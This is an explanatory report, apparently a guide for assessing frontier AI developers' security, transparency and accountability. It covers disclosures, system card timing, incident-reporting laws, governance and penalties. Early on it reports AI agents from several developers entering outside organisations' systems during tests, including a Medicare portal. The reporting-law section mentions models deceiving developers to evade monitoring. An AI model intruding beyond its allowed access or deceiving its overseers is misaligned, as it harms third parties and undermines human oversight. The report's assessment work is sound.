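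The dates matter as much as the number of victims. At least three months passed between the earliest of these evaluations and the disclosure, but *Anthropic finds three hacks by its AI models after OpenAI disclosure* (Young, 2026) places Anthropic's announcement only days after OpenAI's. If Anthropic learned of the breaches during its July review, it was slow to detect them but fairly quick to disclose them. If a company knew in April and waited until July, the evaluation and disclosure dates would be the same, but the failure would be much worse and mostly one of transparency. An assessor needs the date of discovery to distinguish the two cases.

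Meta and Google also disclosed in 2026 that models had entered outside organisations' systems during tests. An OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. All these incidents fall under the second duty, which is to keep a model out of systems it has no permission to use. The Medicare incident would fall under it even if the agent had copied no records, though what the agent did inside the portal affects how serious the failure was.

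It is fairer to compare the number of intrusions developers have disclosed when they have reviewed the same kinds of test over the same period. Anthropic found its three intrusions by searching through old tests, so ranking all developers by this number would favour those that never looked. An assessor can ask each company whether it has done a comparable review.

### Evidence when the details are secret

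Developers have good reasons to keep their defences private. A published list of who can access the weights, and which alarms protect them, would save an attacker weeks of work. But secrecy also hides weak security from outsiders. RAND accepts that companies hold information they can't responsibly share. It also points out that one security team's odd view of the threats can have consequences far beyond its own company.

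The absence of known breaches is also weak evidence that a developer is secure. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. RAND adds that most advanced, long-running intrusions go undiscovered for years.

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American security regimes, in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and drew up options for AI. In the strictest, a government body would inspect developers in person, receive quarterly risk reports and test developers' security by trying to break in. In a milder one, an industry group would set the rules, outside assessors would check compliance, and a public register would list the companies that passed. Mitch and colleagues expect the government version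 to provide the most security at the highest cost. The industry version would probably have weaker rules, because companies could refuse to join if the rules were too strict.

Certified audits and confidential reports to a regulator both let someone with access see the details while the public learns the result. The public part of a certified audit should name the attackers the auditor considered, the systems covered and the date. A thief would learn almost nothing useful from a statement such as "In March, an outside team tested every system that stores or runs our weights against SL3 attackers and found two serious problems, which we have fixed." Confidential reports to a regulator can contain much more, including problems the company hasn't fixed yet, but outsiders have to trust the regulator to understand the reports and act on them.

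Bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws, provide evidence from people the company doesn't manage. The October break-in at Anthropic was made under one. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that researchers at Cathedral, a start-up that does cyber work for the US government, tried for several days without success, then used AI agents, which got in within 12 hours through flaws in other companies' business software. They reached meeting transcripts, salary information and Slack messages. Anthropic said that Cathedral hadn't accessed its source code or weights, and accused the start-up of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Пробили защиту за 12 часов*, the affected software went offline until its makers confirmed they had fixed the flaws.

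The case is good evidence that Anthropic's business systems were vulnerable, because Anthropic itself confirmed the access. The claim that no weights were accessed has weaker support, because it comes only from Anthropic. Even if it is true, other important information may have been exposed. RAND lists messages between staff among the places where valuable know-how is found, although nobody has shown that Cathedral saw any such messages.

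Bug bounties are a limited measure of security. They attract people who want money or publicity, and a company can exclude its most sensitive systems from the programme. A year without a serious report could mean strong defences, low rewards or narrow rules. An assessor should ask which systems testers may attack, what the company pays, and whether any skilled testers have tried.

Time to detection is the most promising figure to publish, because a company can reveal how quickly it notices intruders without explaining how. In the Cathedral case, Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. That is much faster than the months it apparently took to find what its own models had done. This suggests that in 2026 Anthropic was better at detecting people in its business systems than at noticing when its models were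 in other people's systems, though two cases are very little evidence.

A company's detection times can mislead, because it can only time the intrusions it notices. If it detects nine intrusions within a day and never finds the tenth, its records will show that it detected every intrusion within a day. Planned tests solve this problem because the testers know how many attempts they made. Suppose an outside team makes 20 attempts in a year without warning the security staff, who notice 16 of them, half within six hours. The company should report "16 of 20 detected, with a median of six hours". The four misses are the most useful part of the result, since the company could not have counted them from its own records.

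### A certificate for the wrong systems

The most common mistake in assessing security is to accept a general certificate as proof that the model weights are safe. Suppose an assessor asks how a developer protects its weights, and the developer sends a certificate for ISO/IEC 27001, a widely used standard for managing information security. The certificate is genuine and the auditor was competent, but the audit covered email, laptops, payroll and the customer database. The weights are stored on a training cluster in a rented data centre, which the audit did not cover, so the right finding for "restrict access to model weights" is "not shown" rather than "met".

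Assessors can check what a security certificate covers by reading its scope statement and asking where every copy of the model weights is, including copies that researchers use for experiments and copies on a cloud provider's machines. The certificate doesn't cover copies kept outside its scope, however strict the standard is.

Even if a certificate covers the weights, the security it requires may not be enough to stop the attackers in question. RAND's lists include general standards, but only as single items among many. NIST SP 800-171, a set of security requirements for companies that hold sensitive US government information, is one of about 40 entries that SL3 adds to the lower levels. FedRAMP High, a demanding federal standard for cloud services, is one entry under SL4. A developer that meets either standard still has to show that it meets the other entries for that level, such as limiting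 how staff can copy the weights.

A breach of the business systems doesn't show that an intruder could take the weights, which may sit behind several more layers of protection. After the Cathedral break-in, an unnamed US official suggested that if a new start-up could do this, Chinese hackers might not be far behind. That is reasonable only as a comment on Anthropic's business software. Still, an intruder in the business systems has a better starting point for reaching the weights, so an assessor should ask harder questions about how the two are separated. Until Anthropic or an outside tester answers those questions with evidence, the business systems get a "not met" and the weights remain "not shown".

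## Assessing transparency

A developer owes different information to the public, its customers and the authorities, so an assessor should first establish who was owed each disclosure. Reporting a serious incident only to a regulator may fully meet a company's duty, but giving the regulator its safety framework is not enough if the company doesn't also publish it.

### What developers owe each audience

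The table shows the main duties of a large developer under California's SB 53 (AGORA's archived text) and under the safety and security chapter of the EU Code (European Commission, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, 2025).

| Audience | What the developer owes | When |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Its safety framework, and a justification for any material change | Continuously; within 30 days of a change |
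| Public | Summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement | By the day it deploys the model |
| Customers | The model's intended uses, restrictions on use, languages and types of output, and a way to contact the company | By the day it deploys the model |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Reports of critical safety incidents | Within 15 days |
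| The same office | A confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using models internally | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| The EU's AI Office, for signatories of the Code | A full report on the model's risks and safeguards, without redactions except those that national security laws require | By the day the model goes on the market |

A developer can use one system card to disclose everything it must tell the public and its customers about a new model. Smaller frontier developers must disclose only the information for customers. SB 53 doesn't require any developer to tell customers where a model performs badly, although the 2023 White House commitments did cover a model's important limitations. A company could therefore comply with the law without telling a hospital that the model misreads drug doses.

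### Four tests for a disclosure

Assessors can judge any disclosure by whether it is complete, on time, specific enough to check, and true. The examples below concern a fictional developer that must publish a system card with a summary of its tests for biological risk.

| Test | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | The card covers the tests, the results, the outside evaluators' role and the other steps the framework required | The card covers everything except the outside evaluators' role |
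| On time | The card appears on the morning of the release | The card appears three weeks later |
| Specific | "The release version, with refusals switched off, solved 31 of 50 tasks. Our threshold is 40." | "Extensive testing found no unacceptable risk." |
| True | An auditor repeats the test on the same version and gets a similar result | The company's records show that it tested an earlier, weaker version |

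To test completeness, the assessor should draw up a checklist from the requirement before opening the document. Someone who starts with a 200-page system card will tend to judge its contents and overlook omissions.

Specific claims are useful because other people can find mistakes in them. An outsider who gives the invented model the same 50 tasks and sees it solve 45 has a reason to challenge the company. Nobody can test a claim of "no unacceptable risk" this way. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) makes checking slightly easier by requiring large developers to provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format.

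The truth of a company's statements is the hardest part of transparency to test, and without an audit or a leak, an assessor will normally have to record "not shown". SB 53 exempts statements made in good faith, so a false statement isn't always a breach. An assessor should record that the statement was false and, separately, what the company knew when it made it. A literally accurate statement can also mislead. For example, "Outside experts tested the model before release" is misleading if the experts spent one afternoon testing an older version.

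### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best-known attempt to measure transparency across companies is a scorecard by researchers at Stanford and other American universities. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators worth one point each. The average was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the middle group, which averaged 36. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one.

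| Part of the index | Indicators | Average points | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream: data, computing power, labour and cost | 34 | 9.2 | 27% |
| Model: properties, capabilities, risks, safeguards and release | 30 | 13.8 | 46% |
| Downstream: use, impact, monitoring and policies | 36 | 17.8 | 49% |

Companies disclose least about their training data and computing power, and about who uses their models and with what effects. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 upstream points. Most companies publish test results, but often without enough detail for anyone else to repeat the tests. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. Such overlap can inflate a score, and OpenAI worried that it might have inflated Astra's result on ExploitBench.

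The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. But only 9 of the 100 indicators in the 2025 edition were unchanged. Another 55 were new, and the researchers deliberately made several of the others stricter. They also scored xAI, Midjourney, DeepSeek and Alibaba for the first time, and none of the four supplied a report about itself. The number of companies that supplied one fell from 14 to 7. Stanford University (2025) cautions that the criteria changed between editions, so the 17-point drop can't be read as an equal decline in transparency.

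Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its 2024 model, but withheld all three in 2025. When a company stops publishing information it used to disclose, that is better evidence of a decline in transparency than the average score, because it doesn't depend on how the indicators were written.

The scores also reflect how much effort companies put into the exercise. After seeing their draft scores, companies corrected or added to their disclosures, and the average score rose by 9.71 points. For the six companies that sent no report, the researchers compared their own searches with those of an AI agent. The agent missed information they had found on about 8 indicators per company, but found information they had missed on about 13. Specialists can miss this much even after weeks of searching, so public information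 can still reach almost nobody. SB 53 requires developers to publish "clearly and conspicuously" for this reason, and an assessor who finds a safety result only in an obscure appendix should question whether that disclosure meets the requirement.

The index gives the water used in training the same weight as the thresholds for dangerous capabilities. IBM's 95 therefore shows that a company can disclose a great deal, but not that its models are safer than Anthropic's. The scores also describe the flagship models of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 3. For a safety assessment it is more useful to take the relevant indicators, such as those on risk thresholds, outside evaluation before release and measured effects of safeguards, and apply them again to the current model. (Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025. The team states that it had settled the scores by then and that he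 had no further part in the project.)

### Reports to the G7

Companies also report voluntarily under the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 group of large democracies started in 2023. The process produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and since February 2025 the OECD has run a reporting framework in which organisations describe how they follow it. *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025) analyses submissions from 20 organisations in many countries and industries. The submissions cover how each organisation identifies and manages risks, governs itself, marks AI-generated content and supports safety research.

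OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were among the 20. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, reported that the submissions varied widely, partly because the reporting tool had little structure. One company can answer a question by describing a procedure, while another answers with a sentence about its values. Such answers are hard to compare and, even when true, are often not specific enough. Hersey also noted that many organisations cited EU legislation as an influence on their governance, which suggests that binding rules shape even voluntary reports.

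Participation has hardly grown. OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page gives a total of 25 reports for the first round, five more than the abstract of the analysis. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* (2026), a page by a digital policy nonprofit, still listed 25 organisations in May 2026. The OECD has designed a second version of the framework to attract more organisations. An assessor can use a G7 report as a dated company statement, which is most valuable when it contradicts something the company has written elsewhere.

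### When the system card arrives

Timeliness is the easiest of the four tests to apply because it only requires comparing the release dates of the model and its card. When a card is late, people use the model for weeks without knowing what the developer found, and journalists and customers have usually stopped paying attention by the time the card appears.

| Model | First public release | System card or model card | Gap |
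|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025, as an experimental version | Mid-April 2025 | About three weeks |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | None | No card |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 22 May 2025 | 22 May 2025 | None |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | 17 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 | None |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | None |
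| GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | 5 February 2026 | 5 February 2026 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 5 February 2026 | 5 February 2026 | None |

The three gaps in 2025 led to three different arguments. Google argued that the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro was experimental, so a model card wasn't due yet. Critics, including a group of British parliamentarians, replied that the public was already using the model and that Google had broken its international safety pledges. The critics had the better argument about the purpose of a card, because a model can do the same harm whatever the company calls the release. But the pledges were voluntary and didn't define when an experiment becomes a release.

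xAI released Grok 4 with no card at all, and safety researchers at rival companies criticised it publicly. An adviser to xAI said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. Until the card came out six weeks later, nobody outside could see which tests those were. The rivals had a commercial interest in the complaint, though anyone could confirm that the card was missing. OpenAI justified the absence of a card for GPT-4.1 by saying that it wasn't a frontier model, which made the dispute about scope instead of timing.

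By November 2025, both Google and xAI were publishing model cards on release day for their main models. SB 53 has required them to do so since January 2026. Releasing a model without a card, as xAI did with Grok 4, would now be a fairly straightforward breach of the law.

The Gemini defence is harder to rule out. SB 53 has no exception for "experimental" or "preview" models, but a developer could claim that a preview with millions of users was an evaluation, which doesn't count as deployment. An assessor should look at what those users were doing. If they were writing emails and paying for the service, evaluation was not the main purpose.

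The duty is also weak on updates. It covers new models and "substantially modified" versions, but each large developer decides what counts as substantial and explains how in its own framework. A company that sets a high threshold can improve a model several times without publishing a new card. The assessor should compare the card's date with the dates of both the original release and the latest version. The EU Code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to update the reports they give the AI Office on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

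The Code is more lenient about the first report. A signatory can deliver it up to 15 business days late if it has given the AI Office an interim report and the Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The same document could therefore miss California's deadline and still comply with the Code.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Authorities need some information much sooner than a system card can provide it. The deadlines below come from the texts of SB 53, the Illinois act and the EU Code, and from the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), which is part of the RAISE Act.

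| Rule | Ordinary deadline | When the clock starts | Imminent risk of death or serious injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days | When the developer discovers the incident | 24 hours |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | When the developer determines that an incident happened, or has facts that support a reasonable belief | 24 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | When the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief | 24 hours |
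| EU Code: serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | When the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | No separate deadline |
| EU Code: serious cybersecurity breach, including stolen weights | 5 days | Same | No separate deadline |
| EU Code: death | 10 days | Same | No separate deadline |
| EU Code: serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | Same | No separate deadline |

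Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2028 as the start date for the state's core duties. The act applies that date to the safety framework and the yearly audit, but its clause on incident reports sets no date, so anyone assessing an incident in Illinois during 2027 should get legal advice first.

The date a reporting period starts can matter more than its length. Suppose that in March 2027 a thief copies a model's weights and uses them in an attack that injures someone. The developer has good reason to believe this on 4 March and confirms it on 10 March. In New York, the safe course is to report by 7 March. A signatory of the EU Code that knew of its model's involvement on 4 March has until 9 March. In California, the developer could argue that it had until 25 March because it "discovered" the incident only when it was certain. An assessor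 needs the company's internal messages and logs to check any of these dates, because the public announcement won't show when staff first had grounds for suspicion.

A short reporting deadline also does little good if the definition of an incident leaves out the event. In California and Illinois, theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. That part of the definition wouldn't apply if a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most capable model and nobody got hurt. Under the EU Code, developers report the same theft within five days. Both states require developers to report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring, even if nobody is injured, provided that the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

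The three state laws require only a short, plain description in the first report and allow corrections later. The Code requires more, including the chain of events and the harm. It also requires updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of its resolution. The Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

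### Secrecy and its limits

Developers have sound reasons to withhold some information. If a system card included the prompts that got past a model's safeguards, attackers could use them, and a full account of how a biological test works could teach readers some of the knowledge the test is meant to detect. Trade secrets also deserve some protection, because a company that spends heavily to find a better training method will spend less next time if it has to give the method to its competitors.

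When California's legislature passed SB 53, it found that the leading developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail to protect the public. It also argued that authorities can't respond to a danger they don't know about. Secrecy also hurts careful companies, because they can't get credit for precautions that nobody can see.

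Both arguments are right, but about different facts. Assessors can ask what an attacker or a competitor could do with a particular disclosure. An attacker could use a description of the requests a company's filter misses, but a statement that an outside group tested the release version for ten days, with a threshold set before the test, is useful to almost nobody except people judging the company. IBM's score of 95 is some evidence that companies keep more commercial secrets than they need to, although IBM mainly serves other businesses and doesn't have the most dangerous capabilities to describe.

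The usual compromise is to publish a redacted version and give the authorities more. SB 53 allows redactions needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. Illinois has the same rule and will let auditors see the unredacted documents, though the company can require them to read the documents on its premises and take no copies. Under the EU Code, developers give the AI Office the full report and publish a summary if the public needs one to assess or reduce the risk.

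All three states exempt incident reports and summaries of internal risks from public-records requests. The authorities will instead publish yearly reports with anonymous, combined figures on incidents, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. The public will learn roughly how often things go wrong, but not which company was responsible. An outside assessor checking whether a developer reported an incident on time will usually have to write "not shown". The secrecy reduces public accountability, though it may make companies more willing to report doubtful cases early.

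All three states require officials to review incident reports, but SB 53 doesn't require anyone to review the quarterly summaries of internal risk.

### What a long document can leave out

Redaction rules cover only text that a developer wrote and then removed, not facts it never wrote down. A black bar in a system card shows readers that something is missing, and the company has to justify it, but readers can't see when a fact has been left out. SB 53 makes such omissions easy because it requires "summaries" of risk assessments and, as a California State Assembly committee noted, prescribes no particular standards for what the disclosures contain.

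A long report can still leave out important information. A developer might publish 180 pages with results from 60 benchmarks, several charts on hacking ability and a long discussion of the model's character, but include only one sentence on the only test that decides whether the model needs extra safeguards. That sentence says the company "considered the totality of the evidence" and judged the model to be below the threshold. The report makes the company seem open, but readers can't tell whether the result was far below the threshold or just under it.

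OpenAI's publications on Astra are far more informative than that, and include results that embarrass the company. But they are not specific about the failure rate OpenAI was willing to tolerate, which is a decisive point.

An assessor can guard against this by choosing the decisive questions in advance. For a dangerous capability, these might be which version the developer tested, how close the result came to the threshold, how often the safeguards failed, and what access outside testers had. A short card that answers all four is more transparent than a long one that answers two. The assessor should put any unanswered questions to the company directly and record the replies. A company that gives a specific reason for withholding an answer, such as a flaw it hasn't fixed yet, has a better case than one that refers the assessor back to the same 180 pages.

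## Assessing accountability

A developer can publish every test result on time and still have nobody responsible for the release, so an assessor of accountability asks who makes decisions, who can stop a release, who can speak up, and who bears the consequences.

### Who decides

The table compares the written powers at three leading developers. It uses the safety frameworks that the Future of Life Institute reviewed for its 2026 index, which covers evidence up to early June.

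| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves a release | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The company's leadership | Not clearly stated |
| Who advises | The Responsible Scaling Officer | The Safety Advisory Group | The AGI Safety Council reviews how the company applies the framework |
| Who oversees the decision | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The board's Safety and Security Committee | No board committee named |
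| Who outside management can stop a release | Unclear, except where the board and the Trust must approve | The Safety and Security Committee | Unclear |

Anthropic answers the first question most clearly. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the safety policy, shares the decision with the chief executive. The officer also interprets the policy and receives reports of violations by the company, which is a lot of power for one person. Staff can report a violation to an executive who doesn't work under the officer, and complaints about the officer go to a board member.

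If a safety decision at Google DeepMind went wrong, an outsider would struggle to say who was responsible. According to the Future of Life Institute's comparison of 2025 policies, an earlier version of the company's framework sent safety plans to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" and gave three councils as examples. Meta's policy is better on this point because its Chief AI Officer approves each deployment, but the policy doesn't specify what power Meta's board has over that decision.

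The institute criticised OpenAI because its leadership can override the Safety Advisory Group, and recommended removing that power. The people who can overrule the safety experts are also under the most pressure to launch. But giving the group the final say would have drawbacks too, because its members are employees and a chief executive with no power over a release could blame them for it. An override is easier to defend if it is recorded, so for each release an assessor should ask for the group's recommendation, the final decision, the reasons for any difference between them, and the name of the person who signed the decision.

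### Who can stop a release

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five members with no financial stake in the company. They can choose and remove a growing share of the board, eventually a majority. For a particular release, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the risk report and then send it to the board and the Trust. The institute couldn't tell whether either body can veto the decision. Both bodies must approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that the company adds little to the risk its competitors already create. A veto is sensible here because almost any company could use that argument to excuse almost any release.

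A large enough majority of stockholders can change the arrangement. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in 2026, so an assessor should check the listing documents to see who will hold the votes needed to change it.

Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, doubts that such structures matter much. She compares Google, an ordinary for-profit company, with OpenAI and Anthropic, and argues that all three choose money when it conflicts with their mission. Training models is expensive, and a filing she cites shows that Anthropic made an operating loss of $1.26 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The financial pressure is real, but her claim about all three companies is too strong, since Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract because it would not allow unrestricted use of its model. Still, losing one contract costs much less than withholding a flagship model for a year, a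 choice no company's board has publicly faced.

### OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general

OpenAI has the most detailed written veto because California and Delaware insisted on it. The company began as a nonprofit and later wanted a structure more attractive to investors. In October 2025 the two states' attorneys general agreed not to object to the change in return for 20 concessions. According to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), these concessions ensure that charitable assets serve their intended purpose and that "safety will be prioritized".

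The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must consider the public as well as its shareholders. Three of the concessions matter most for decisions about safety:

- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
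- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation and can require the company to reduce risks, including by halting a release.
- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. This power comes from a special class of stock, so the Foundation could sell its 26% equity stake and still control the board, as Fortune (2026) points out.

If a launch would bring in $2 billion but carried a disputed safety risk, an ordinary director could weigh the money against the risk. An OpenAI director can't count the money as a gain for shareholders, but could argue that the mission needs it. The concession therefore restricts the reasons directors can give more than the decisions they can reach.

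The articles of incorporation don't define "safety and security" either. If OpenAI cuts the team that monitors its test environments, that could be a security decision or an ordinary budget decision, and the directors may consider profit only if it is a budget decision. The mission statement also provides less guidance than it once did. Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*, by a scholar of nonprofit accountability, reports that OpenAI dropped the word in a tax filing released in November 2025.

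Not For Private Gain, a coalition of lawyers and advocates, campaigned against OpenAI's original restructuring plan. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the final deal contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but a substantial improvement on that plan. In September 2026, the coalition checked OpenAI's record against 20 commitments.

| Verdict of Not For Private Gain (2026) | Commitments | Example |
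|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The safety committee can require a delay, and has asked for some |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | The committee has a contractual right to approve the company's actions |
| Partially compliant | 1 | The company reduces risks to teenagers |
| Uncertain or too early to judge | 3 | The company publishes a yearly report on its mission |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Directors consider only the mission on safety and security |

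"Presumed compliant" is generous, because it mostly means that nothing public contradicts OpenAI. An assessor who requires evidence would record "not shown" for most of those eight. For example, the contract that gives the committee its approval right isn't public.

The coalition's case on the mission-only duty is also unproven. The coalition argues that the Hugging Face intrusion in July, and OpenAI's decision to resume testing after earlier warning signs, cast doubt on whether the company puts safety first. They do, but careless directors could have made the same mistakes without considering profit. Board minutes would help settle whether profit influenced their decisions.

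The complaint about resources is stronger. The committee consists of part-time board members, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The Foundation had no chief executive and had made its first full-time hires only in March 2026. A committee that gets all its information from the company can't easily discover what the company hasn't mentioned. If the coalition is wrong, OpenAI could show it by publishing how many people work for the committee.

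OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a point-by-point reply, so its answer has to be inferred from its conduct and from testimony. In May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, committee chair Zico Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to models and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said that nobody at the company had pushed back. This is evidence that the committee intervenes, but Kolter didn't say publicly which models were involved or why, and it is unclear what would have happened if the company had refused a request.

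Other testimony was less helpful to OpenAI. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the for-profit company as the part that "ensures safety" and the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization", but the agreements give the Foundation a much larger role.

OpenAI has since met one commitment that the coalition had listed as unfinished. The agreements required a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board, and on 9 September OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety. *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy page from October 2026, dismisses this as a last-minute minimum, but the appointment came about six weeks before the deadline. Its better criticism is that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, so they would have to overrule themselves. By the coalition's count, six of the ten directors in place when Christiano joined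 had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. The company's board decides whether such ties compromise a director's independence.

The coalition also noticed that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for judging thresholds and safeguards, but its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 does not. If California's SB 53 makes only the newer framework binding, OpenAI could bypass the group without breaking the law.

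OpenAI's critics overlap, so an assessor shouldn't treat them as independent. Two of the five people who signed the coalition's report work for the advocacy group Encode, whose general counsel had already criticised OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex. Encode's founder sits on the panel that graded OpenAI for the Future of Life Institute.

### Who can speak up

Employees often notice a problem before the board does. The Future of Life Institute scored whistleblower policies on 29 items, each worth up to 10 points and drawn mainly from international standards and an EU directive. The table shows the averages for the four highest-scoring companies.

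| Part of the policy | What a sound policy contains | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels and coverage | Several ways to report, anonymous two-way contact, and protection for contractors and former staff | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Protection | Confidentiality, a list of forbidden reprisals, and no gagging clauses on safety | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Investigation | An impartial recipient, a reply within 7 days, feedback within 3 months, and a right of appeal | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
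| Checks on the system | Staff training, figures on outcomes, and outside certification | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| AI-specific rules | Protection for reporting breaches of the safety framework or deception of evaluators and regulators | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| Overall | | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 |

xAI scored 1.0, and the other four companies 0.5 or less. The institute gave no points where it found no information, so a zero may mean a missing rule or an undisclosed one. The scores can also be too strict. Anthropic got nothing for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, although its policy sends complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to a board member.

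The companies are much better at inviting reports than at committing to deal with them. None of the nine policies included a commitment to monitor for retaliation for a year after an investigation ends, although a manager can easily delay retaliating for a few months.

SB 53 fills some of these gaps. A developer may not retaliate against a covered employee who tells the authorities about a breach of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Employees can bring their own lawsuits and seek an injunction, according to The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The law also requires monthly updates for staff who raise concerns, which is stricter than the three-month standard in the table.

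The law's weakness is that it protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. This clearly covers a safety tester who reports a hidden test result, but probably not a salesperson who overhears and reports the same result, or a contractor. An assessor should therefore check whether the company's own policy covers the people the law leaves out.

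How a company treats its critics is better evidence than its policy, but the cases are hard to interpret. Meta scored 4.7 for its policy while enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, who faces a $50,000 penalty each time she breaks it. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination, and outsiders can't tell whether her opposition played any part. OpenAI's dismissal of three employees in October, described earlier, is hard to interpret for the same reason.

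Accusations of retaliation can also fail. A Google sales employee in Britain claimed that the company had punished her for reporting a manager, and a judge dismissed all her claims. An assessor should record the allegation, the company's response and any ruling separately, and shouldn't score a company by the number of allegations against it.

An absence of reported whistleblower cases is just as hard to interpret. The institute found none at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, but their staff may have had nothing to report or may have been afraid to speak up. An anonymous staff survey would help to distinguish the two. As a benchmark, the institute suggests that at least 70% of staff should agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear.

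### Who bears the consequences

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide yearly turnover. The table applies both limits to three revenue figures.

| Revenue | $1 million as a share of it | 3% of it |
|---|---|---|
| $40 billion, as an annual rate | 0.0025% | $1.2 billion |
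| $33.2 billion, which Anthropic reported for the first nine months of 2026 | 0.0030% | $996 million |
| $26 billion, booked by an invented company over a full year | 0.0038% | $780 million |

A company with annual revenue of $40 billion takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes. At $1 million per violation, California would have to prove 1,200 separate violations to match the maximum EU fine for that company.

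Companies usually calculate an annual revenue rate by multiplying a recent month's revenue by twelve, so the rate can exceed the turnover they book. At the invented company in the last row, monthly revenue rose steadily from $1 billion in January to $3.33 billion in December. Its annual rate in December was $40 billion, but it booked only $26 billion during the year. The EU limit applies to turnover, so the maximum fine on that year's figures is $780 million, not $1.2 billion. A regulator may also impose a fine far below either limit.

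The White House accord of September 2026 has no legal force, so a signatory that abandons its promised controls faces no penalty under it.

Lawsuits may cost developers much more than penalties under SB 53. Families and users have sued OpenAI for wrongful death, psychological manipulation and negligence, and Google also faces wrongful-death claims. In a child safety case, a jury found against Meta for $375 million, which is 375 times the maximum SB 53 penalty for one violation. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reported that 42 state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI over user safety, data practices and child protection. The Federal Trade Commission has since demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents. Except for the finding against Meta, these cases remain allegations until a court or regulator decides them.

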